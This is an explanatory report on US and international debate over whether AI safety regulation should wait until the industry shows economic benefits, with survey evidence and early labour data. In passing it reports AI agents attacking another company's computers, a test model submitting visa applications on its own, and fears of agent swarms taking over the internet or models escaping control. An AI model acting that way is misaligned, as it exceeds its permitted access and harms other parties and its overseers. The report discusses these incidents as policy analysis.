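# Should AI safety rules wait until the industry has shown economic benefits?

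## The dispute and the rules already in force

In September 2026, the timing of government safety rules for artificial intelligence became an open dispute in the United States. The heads of several leading AI companies asked for slower development and more public oversight, and President Donald Trump refused. The broader debate is between two positions. Supporters of the benefits-first position think new AI rules should wait until the industry has shown concrete economic gains, while supporters of the guardrails-now position want governments to adopt binding safety rules without waiting for proof of those gains.

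AI safety regulation means binding public rules intended to prevent serious harm from AI systems, which excludes companies' voluntary promises. A guardrail is any particular safety requirement, such as a duty to report accidents or obtain a licence. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build.

### The exchange of September 2026

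On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, a New York Times report (Isaac, 2026), quotes his argument that investment in risk prevention is not enough by itself and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. Amodei also wanted independent auditors to check the companies against safety standards, and he urged countries to cooperate on rules.

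He had two reasons, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026): AI systems were getting better at building their own successors, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. Pressure also came from inside the industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the field and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

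Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon wrote that they agreed with the slower pace. This did not commit them to supporting regulation, because companies can slow down alone or together without a government compelling them. Altman's post asked for the government's help with "international coordination", a much smaller request than a licensing agency. In the reports of that weekend, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the slowdown without calling for a particular law.

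Trump replied on Monday, September 14, in a series of social media posts. He called the danger to humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had. He added that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and he mocked the business sense of executives who ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sided with him and called the risks overblown. Huang has an obvious interest, since a slower build-out means fewer chips sold, though the executives on the other side have interests too.

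Vice President JD Vance took up that last point more guardedly the same day. He told reporters that AI had risks as well as benefits, and that the administration wanted "to make sure that we regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. But he found it strange that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) notes that he named no company and did not explain what any of them stood to gain. Asked who should lead, he said that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any regulatory regime, so that it would last.

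Trump and Vance distrust the same request for opposite reasons. Trump complains that strong rules would ruin the companies asking for them, while Vance's Trojan horse comparison suggests that the rules would secretly help those companies. Both could be right about different rules. A hard cap on development would hurt the leading companies, while expensive paperwork requirements could hurt small rivals more. Neither man said which rules he had in mind, and much of the September exchange is similarly vague.

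Congress did not settle the matter. House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, while Democrats pressed for a stronger response. The split was not purely partisan, since the Republican senator Josh Hawley had just opened an investigation into OpenAI over the July attack. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes lawmakers in both parties who agreed that more guardrails were needed but doubted that Congress could produce any. By late September, the opinion column *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the stance of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

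### The September 29 order and the task force

The executive order that Trump signed on September 29 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI. The order also instructs Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a definition for Congress within 60 days, by November 28. That draft could affect which systems later laws regulate, because a statute reaches only the systems that its definition covers.

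*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that company heads signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House on the same day, and that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That position is less favorable to regulation than "regulate smartly" two weeks before.

Trump announced the task force separately, in a social media post on October 4, and called it the Super Intelligence Force. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head, and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management as its other leaders. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according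 to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). That period began when the group adopted its charter on October 15, so the report is due around February 12, 2027.

At that first meeting the group agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". That warning does not create a legal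 duty to report incidents, and the companies' firmest obligations to report come from elsewhere.

The administration is divided. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael and the investor David Sacks fear that rules would slow model development or reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to write rules as if knowledge stood still, because they would have unintended consequences. He said it was too early to know what the group would recommend, though one possible outcome was dividing AI regulation among existing federal agencies.

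### Six kinds of guardrail

People who say they support or oppose AI "regulation" may mean very different things. Safety requirements fall into six kinds, which differ a good deal in what they demand and when.

- Disclosure rules make a developer publish or hand over information. For example, a company must post on its website, before it releases a model, which dangerous abilities it tested for and what it found.
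- Incident reporting makes a developer tell a public authority when something has gone wrong. A company whose agents break into another firm's computers must notify an agency within a set number of days.
- Outside audit brings in somebody whom the developer does not control. An independent inspector reads the company's test records each year and certifies whether it followed its own safety plan, much as accountants certify a firm's books.
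- Licensing before release forbids a developer to offer a model until an authority has approved it. American drug makers already live under this arrangement: they may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trials.
- Liability is a company's legal duty to pay for harm it has caused, which a court decides after the harm. A hospital whose records an AI agent has destroyed sues the developer for the loss.
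- Limits on development restrict what a company may build, whether or not it plans to release it. A government might forbid training any model with more than a fixed amount of computing until the developer can show that it can control the result.

An objection to one kind of rule often doesn't apply to another. Trump's charge that regulation would bankrupt the industry has some force against limits on development and slow licensing, but very little against a duty to report accidents, which takes some staff time and causes the company some embarrassment. Kupor's worry that rules go out of date applies mainly to rules that contain a technical threshold, such as a figure for computing power. A liability rule contains no such figure, because a court looks at what the company did and what happened.

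The other side's proposals can also be judged separately, and someone could reasonably accept Amodei's proposal for auditors but reject his slowdown. The auditors fall under outside audit. The slowdown would become regulation only if governments turned it into a limit on development, the most demanding of the six.

The six also differ in when they take effect. Licensing and limits on development apply before a model is released, so they can prevent a first disaster but can also block a harmless product. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, though the prospect of a lawsuit encourages caution before then. Disclosure, audit and incident reporting mostly produce information. They don't stop anything on their own, but without them a government will struggle to decide whether it needs stronger rules.

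### What binds developers in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute aimed at the safety of frontier models. ABC News reported in mid-September that Congress "has refrained from imposing rules". General law still applies, with no exemption for AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that lies about its safety testing risks a case. State law on negligence and defective products lets injured people sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer intentionally, but that is hard to apply when software agents break in without any employee telling them to.

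The federal government briefly required more. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on returning to office in 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the revocation as removing "overreaching and harmful" policies. It also cites the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for removing burdensome regulation.

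Trump did not issue his fuller order on AI until June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry". The order also provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Accounts of its effect on new models differ. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* says the order gives the government frontier models for 30 days before anyone else. If companies had to comply, that would come close to licensing. But Curi describes the Commerce Department's model reviews, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as voluntary. That fits the order's language about collaboration better, and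 it would mean a company could decline a review without breaking any rule.

The binding rules written for AI therefore come from American states and from abroad.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Up to $1 million per violation |
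| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers, on thresholds like California's | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025; the European Commission can fine companies since August 2, 2026 | Any company offering such models in the EU; stricter duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
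| China's interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 15, 2023 | Generative AI services offered to the public in China | Penalties under cybersecurity and data laws; suspension of service |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of a few listed ways, such as through help with making a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident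 to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require an outside audit or a licence, and it lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, provided that they publish their approach and follow it.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a good example of what Kupor objects to, since a cleverly trained model might be just as dangerous with less computing. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. These recommendations do not change the law by themselves, so the objection still partly applies.

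New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's model, because Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that the legislature amend it to be more like California's. The main differences are that New York requires faster reporting, within 72 hours of a developer concluding that a safety incident has occurred, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise frontier developers.

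The European Union is the strictest of the Western regulators, and its AI Act requires more of the companies. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, including by deliberately attacking it, and reduce any risks found. The provider must also report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU. Since February 2025, the act has also banned some uses of AI, including certain forms of social scoring. Its rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply in August 2026. After the European Commission proposed a delay, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone these rules to December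 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

China comes closest to licensing. A company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and in practice it does so before launch. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an opinion piece in Eco-Business, presents these rules as an extensive framework for AI risks. They are extensive, but much of the assessment is about preventing politically unacceptable output, not a runaway agent or a biological weapon. The rules still weaken the simplest version of Trump's argument about China, which is that America's rival develops AI without any constraint.

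The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. A budget bill in the summer of 2025 included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump issued the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It announces a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force (separate from the Super Intelligence Force) solely to challenge state AI laws. The order singles out as its example a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which is not a safety law in the sense used here.

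An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 binds the companies it covers until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. The litigation task force can ask a court to do the former, and Congress had not passed an overriding law by mid-September 2026. The December order still matters to the question of waiting because it calls for curbing state laws until a national standard exists, while the administration has not moved quickly to write binding national safety rules. If the task force wins in court before such a standard arrives, American developers would be left with only general law and their own promises.

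### Three questions that the debate runs together

The dispute involves three separate questions: whether any rule is needed, whether a new one is needed, and whether it is needed now. Participants in the September exchange often answered one of these but sounded as if they had answered all three.

Trump came nearest to answering no to the first question, since a rule has nothing to prevent if the danger is a hoax. But he also claimed that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Control at a president's discretion can be fast and severe, but companies cannot know the conditions in advance, and the results depend on the judgment of whoever is president. Anyone who approves of such interventions accepts that some models need restraint, and disagrees with Amodei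 mainly about whether it should follow published rules.

Whether a new rule is needed depends on what existing rules miss, which varies by type of guardrail. A federal incident-reporting requirement would be new, but frontier developers must already report incidents to California and, in Europe, to the European Commission. General liability law applies throughout the United States. Neither federal law nor California's SB 53 requires outside audits or licensing, or limits development. Someone can therefore think AI is dangerous and want binding rules, yet oppose a new federal disclosure law because it would repeat what California and the EU already require. That argument is weaker if its supporters also want to eliminate the state laws.

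The careful version of the benefits-first position concerns only whether to act now. Its supporters accept that a new rule may be needed one day but want evidence of jobs and prosperity first. Employment or productivity data are relevant to that request, but they cannot show whether an AI agent is dangerous or whether existing law would cover the harm. Vance's statements fit here better than with Trump's, because he accepted that the risks were real and left open when and how to regulate. Kupor's warning about static rules also concerns timing, but it has no natural end date because knowledge about AI will still be changing in 2030.

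Those who want rules sooner argue that AI is improving faster than governments can act. In an earlier essay, Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to pass a law, while AI can go in that time from a toy to having the abilities of a country of geniuses. In his September essay, he put the dangerous swarm six to twelve months away, between March and September 2027. The Super Intelligence Force is due to finish in mid-February. If Amodei is right about the dates, a federal rule delayed until the group gives its advice would have about one month to pass before that period begins, and about seven before it ends.

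## The argument for showing benefits first

The case for making AI safety rules wait rests on four premises, each of which a later section tests:

1. AI will bring large economic gains, such as new jobs, higher output and cheaper goods (*What the evidence shows about jobs* and *What the evidence shows about productivity and prosperity*).
2. New rules adopted now would reduce those gains or delay them (*What new rules would cost*).
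3. Existing law and the companies' own interest in avoiding disasters can contain the harm in the meantime (*Whether companies and the courts can keep AI safe without new rules*).
4. Governments can add rules later and lose little by having waited (*Whether to act now or wait for more evidence*).

The argument needs all four premises. If AI brings only small gains, postponing rules protects little. If the gains are large but a particular rule would not reduce them, there is no reason to postpone that rule. Even a rule that would reduce the gains may be worth having now if waiting could allow a disaster that neither the courts nor the companies would prevent.

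The full argument is a reconstruction from the views of politicians, economists and lobbyists who oppose new rules. Each of those discussed below defends part of it, but none says outright that rules must wait until the industry has shown benefits, and several are waiting for something else.

### Who defends which premise

Vice President Vance combined the first two premises in Paris in February 2025, in his first major policy speech in office. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, report his warning that a new industrial revolution "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators". The argument doesn't need a claim this strong, since it would be enough for overregulation to delay the revolution. The claim is also hard to dispute because nobody favors overregulation, so the premise can be tested only when somebody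 names a rule and estimates its cost.

Michael Kratsios has taken the same message abroad. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he recalled that Vance had tried to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". On September 1, 2026, he asked the G20, a group of large economies whose ministers were meeting in North Carolina, to adopt principles on new technologies. Rozen and Whittington of Reuters report that he told the delegates policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", and that he said countries that signed would avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI.

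The text the ministers adopted is milder. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) never names AI. Under it, governments aim to apply existing sector rules where appropriate and to reserve new ones for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They also aim to consider the opportunity cost of delayed adoption, "among other factors". The second and third premises therefore appear in a weak form, but the text contains no instruction to hold back safety rules until growth arrives. In a press statement that MeriTalk quotes, Kratsios predicted that flexible frameworks "will drive economic growth and prosperity".

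A supporter of guardrails could sign this document. An attack like the one on Hugging Face is a plausible "novel consideration", since existing computer crime law fits it badly. The ministers' accompanying statement, which the Commerce Department published, pairs maximizing benefits with "protecting our peoples from risks". At the same meeting, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged governments to establish safety testing, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. The American position also suits American companies. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) notes that nearly all of the biggest AI companies are American and want either less regulation or a role in writing it.

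The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes the most developed case for waiting. He made it in July 2026 on a podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, while criticizing *We Must Act Now* (2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab statement in which sixteen Nobel laureates and others called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. Cochrane starts by presuming that markets work. He argues that anyone who wants a regulation should document a market failure, show how the regulation would fix it, and consider how regulators might fail. He thinks nobody has done that for AI beyond saying that "it could do something", and he advises that we "wait and see" until someone does.

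Cochrane is waiting for evidence of harm. He hopes that AI will be a defining technology of the age, but he said that it had not yet made a big impact on the productivity or employment statistics, and he did not propose introducing rules once it had. Even if AI made everyone richer tomorrow, he would see no case for a rule without a market failure. Mani Basharzad, writing for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) in August 2026, also argues that government may intervene when real market failures emerge, and he asks where one is today.

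Cochrane defends the second and fourth premises mainly with historical examples. He argues that governments shut off nuclear power for a generation over vague fears, which led to expensive electricity and a climate problem. Europe did much the same with genetically modified food. These cases suggest that a premature rule can be hard to undo, which is a real drawback. He cites aviation to support the claim that rules can come later. Early airplanes were dangerous, yet no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps, and people fixed problems as they arose.

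The aviation example supports his argument less than he suggests. Congress introduced federal licensing of pilots and aircraft in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, before the industry had delivered mass travel. Very few Americans had ever flown, and safety rules helped the industry persuade them to board. Early crashes also killed only a handful of people at a time, in one place, so the country could learn from them without suffering widespread harm.

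Much of what Cochrane says about reacting "in real time" concerns job losses, where it is most convincing because unemployment figures come out every month and a government can respond to a rise. He also applies the reasoning to cybersecurity, which worries him more than jobs. But a swarm of agents of the kind Amodei fears would do its damage in days, leaving a government little time to respond.

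He separately objects that licensing will lead to censorship, because an official who must approve a chatbot will soon ask it who won the 2020 election, or about Tiananmen Square. China's pre-launch assessments, which deal largely with political content, support his claim. A licence limited to tests for hacking or biological weapons would give officials fewer chances to censor, though they might expand the tests. The objection does not apply to a duty to report accidents.

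Steven Sinofsky, who formerly ran major products at Microsoft, defends the third premise most clearly. In *Steven Sinofsky*, a conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z, Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss why existing laws may already cover many of the risks people attribute to AI. Cochrane relies more on competition. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, his 2024 essay argues that free competition in civil society, media and academia will deal with AI's ill effects.

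Sinofsky also comes closest to saying "not yet". The subtitle of the July conversation is "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet", and he argues that governments are rushing to regulate before they fully understand the technology. He wants them to wait until they understand it, not until it has produced economic benefits. He made a similar complaint in 2023, calling President Biden's order "premature" in his essay *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. Models improved enormously between the two statements, so he needs to state what would end the wait.

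In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) objected to "overly broad measures" but did not ask that safety rules wait until the industry had shown economic benefits. He spoke to the Senate Banking Committee in June for the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group whose 80 member companies include frontier developers. He explained that a rule on models could change how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centers, which would alter the demand for chips. He also asked Congress to increase funding for the federal center that tests frontier models.

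Flynn's testimony suggests that the economic benefits have already begun to appear. He said AI is "shifting and creating jobs, not replacing them", and cited LinkedIn data showing 1.3 million new jobs and an industry study that found data centers support 5.5 million. A month later, Cochrane called the effects on jobs and productivity "totally hypothetical". Yet both warn against broad new rules. If showing benefits were the real condition for regulation, Flynn should think the industry had begun to meet it, and the two men should disagree about what to do next.

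### Benefits as a bargain with the public

People who ask to see benefits first may be making either of two arguments. The first is that a government must weigh what a safety rule would save against what it would cost, and it can't do that without knowing what AI is worth. The second is that people accept cars and power stations despite the danger because they get something in return, and they would accept AI's risks too if the industry delivered jobs and prosperity.

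In September 2026, polling showed that the AI industry had little public consent. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Only 11% thought AI was having a positive effect, while 39% called it negative. The other half were unsure or did not answer, so visible benefits could still win people over. But most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

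Other polls from the same weeks agree:

| Poll | Adults asked | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, ending September 20 | 1,277 | 55% said slowing AI development would be good, 13% bad; 73% put safe development above staying ahead of other countries, 23% the reverse |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 | 81% put safety before innovation; 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies; 53% expected more harm than good in their daily lives |
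| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 | 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 54% of Republicans; 8% said too slowly |

The Quinnipiac poll included the question closest to this dispute. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority favored making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed the technology down. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, most voters wanted the government to write new AI regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

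These answers have limits. Opinion might calm down, since the September polls followed closely on Amodei's essay and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. People also want several things at once. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC survey were about equally likely to call technological innovation an important priority, along with human control and the protection of workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that the public is hopeful about scientific advances and wants to slow AI but not stop it. None of these questions specified what people would have to give up for safety, such as a certain number of jobs for a certain reduction in risk.

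Still, the consent reading gives little support to the benefits-first position. If companies earn consent by delivering prosperity, that consent cannot justify leaving them unregulated beforehand. Most respondents also seem to treat safety as one condition of their tolerance, not as something to discuss once the money has come in. And national gains may not satisfy those who bear the burdens. Some 72% told Quinnipiac that they would oppose a new data center in their own community, up from 65% in March, even though many of the jobs Flynn cites come from data centers.

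### From "AI is beneficial" to "no rule yet"

If benefits are evidence, their effect on the case for a rule depends on how they enter the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000, and that a rule would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall from 10 to 5. If the rule costs 2, society gains 3 on average by adopting it.

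This calculation leaves out the benefits of AI, so the rule gains 3 whether AI is worth 100 or 1,000 to the economy. In general, a rule is worth having when the reduction in the probability of disaster, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the rule's cost. The benefits of AI matter only if they change one of those three quantities.

The size of AI's benefits may well change the cost of a safety rule. Suppose the rule saves 5 by preventing losses, but slows the whole industry and so costs 2% of whatever AI yields. If AI yields 100, the rule costs 2, for a net gain of 3. If AI yields 1,000, the rule costs 20, for a net loss of 15. The break-even yield is 250. But a more productive AI is probably also more powerful and more widely used, so the possible loss may grow too. If it grows in proportion to the yield, the rule again produces a net gain.

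| Assumption | Net gain when AI yields 100 | Net gain when AI yields 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule costs a flat 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| The rule costs 2% of the yield | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 20 = −15 |
| The rule costs 2% of the yield, and the possible loss grows with the yield | 5 − 2 = 3 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

So AI's enormous benefits are a reason to delay a rule only if the rule would take a share of them, which is far more plausible for some guardrails than for others. Reporting an accident takes about as much staff time whether AI adds a little to national income or a lot, but a limit on development or a slow licence does take a share. Cochrane gives a frontier model a commercial half-life of about six months. On that figure, a three-month wait for a licence would cost the developer roughly 29% of what the model could have earned. Society would lose less than the developer, because older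 models would stay on sale and rivals would face the same wait.

Where the cost is proportional, the arithmetic even favors putting the rule before the benefits. In the table's second row, the rule is worth its cost only while AI yields less than 250. A government guided by current yields would therefore regulate early and relax the rule once AI had shown higher yields. Somebody who already expects a yield of 1,000 would reject the rule today based on that forecast, without needing to wait for a demonstration, and would have even less reason to want the rule afterward.

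Waiting for benefits can make economic sense if safety rules cost the same however much the industry earns. A cost of 50 would ruin an industry that earns 20 but hardly affect one that earns 1,000, so it could be wise to let the industry grow first. This resembles the argument for protecting infant industries from foreign competition, and it is a fair point about start-ups. Cochrane adds that even the big AI companies were not yet making money. But Flynn's members are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, so the comparison with infant industries fits them poorly, and lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California largely did in SB 53.

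### Drug law took the opposite order

American drug law is difficult to reconcile with the benefits-first position. From 1938, a company had to show the federal government that a new drug was safe before selling it. Until 1962, it did not have to prove that the drug worked.

The 1938 law followed a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the mixture for safety. Officials could act against it mainly because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol when it had none. This case weakens the argument for relying on existing law. Sulfanilamide was a real medical advance, and doctors had good evidence that it cured infections, but that evidence was irrelevant to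 the deaths because the solvent caused them.

Thalidomide led to the 1962 requirement. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. A reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market by asking for better evidence of safety. She could do this because Congress had given the agency that power without waiting for the drug industry to prove its benefits.

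Supporters of waiting can also cite this history, since Congress legislated within about a year of the deaths in 1937 and the drug industry went on to prosper. That fits the fourth premise, provided the first disaster is small enough to recover from. But the comparison is imperfect, because a drug has a stated use and a dose, and researchers can try it on a few thousand patients, while a general-purpose model has countless uses and no agreed trial. Regulators also weigh a drug's safety against its benefits. A poisonous cancer drug may be acceptable if it saves lives, while a headache pill with the same side effects would not be. Benefits therefore belong in the decision about a particular product, but it doesn't follow that a whole industry should show them before anyone may check for danger.

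### What would count as a demonstration

The benefits-first position has no agreed test for when AI's benefits have been shown. Cochrane's interviewer, Ryan Bourne, said technologists talk of growth jumping from about 2.5% a year to 10, 15 or 20%, while he thought most economists would call an extra half a percentage point a big effect. Cochrane noted that even the greatest inventions of the past never produced growth of 10 or 15%. AI may never meet that standard. Half a point is more realistic, but growth ordinarily varies by more than that from year to year, so economists might need years of data to be sure of the effect. Cochrane expects productivity to rise slowly.

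The choice of measure also matters, because one measure can improve while another gets worse. Cochrane recalls that when automated looms came to Britain in the early 1800s, cloth became cheap and textile jobs multiplied, but skilled weavers lost wages. Someone who measured only output would have considered the benefits proven despite the weavers' losses. With AI, national income could similarly rise while young people find it harder to get a first job.

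No one has the task of judging whether the benefits have been shown, either. The companies have an interest in the answer, and so does any administration that has promised a boom. Flynn supports three bills intended to help Congress understand AI's effects on work, including one on an "Economy of the Future Commission". Such a body could make the judgment, but Congress would have to say in advance which finding would trigger which rule, and Flynn's testimony does not propose this.

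If the benefits fail to appear, a supporter of waiting might conclude that the industry needed more time. Good and bad results would then both count against rules, and the condition would have no effect on the decision. Under both readings of "benefit", however, a lack of benefits strengthens the case for rules. If benefits are evidence, a low yield means that rules have less to destroy. If benefits are how the industry earns consent, it has failed to earn it.

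The best reply is that an AI too weak to affect the economy much may also be too weak to cause a catastrophe, which would make rules less necessary. This assumes that economic value and danger grow together. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the same month that Cochrane found AI in wide use but with no visible effect on productivity or labor statistics.

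## What the evidence shows about jobs

Economists now have enough data to check Flynn's statement that AI is creating jobs and Cochrane's that its effects on employment are still hypothetical. In the United States and Denmark, they have found no large overall loss of jobs to AI, and no overall gain that they can trace to it. They have also found a marked drop in the hiring of young people for the work that AI does best, but they disagree about whether AI caused it.

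### What a count of new jobs leaves out

The 1.3 million new jobs that Flynn cited from LinkedIn are a gross figure, which doesn't subtract the jobs that disappeared. American employers hire about five million people in a typical month, and nearly as many leave their jobs. Even if all 1.3 million jobs were in the United States, they would equal about a week's hiring. Some of the people who became AI engineers would have found other engineering work, so the figure overstates how much their jobs added to total employment.

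Most researchers studying the net effect start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In a widely used measure that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half if the model would need additional software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and four count in full and two as half, its exposure is 50%. Exposure doesn't predict job losses. If accountants can work twice as fast, firms may need half as many of them, or cheaper accounting may attract enough new clients to keep them all busy.

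Researchers also need a comparison group, because other changes were affecting employment at the same time. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. Suppose employment falls 5% in an occupation exposed to AI but rises 3% in occupations that AI hardly affects. Using a method called difference-in-differences, economists would estimate that AI lowered employment growth in the exposed occupation by 8 percentage points. That estimate is right only if employment in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI, and most of the dispute over AI and jobs is about whether this assumption is true.

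### Young workers in American payrolls

The most discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, divide them into fifths and compare how employment in each age group has changed since November 2022.

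The sample showed no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below what it would have been had it grown as much as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

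Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs also fell. The 19% gap partly reflects growth in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that AI cost 19% of these young people their jobs. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026, these numbers were about 51 and 47, for a total of 98. That is still a poor result when employment in the whole sample grew by 6%, but the mix of jobs young people held changed much more than the number who were employed.

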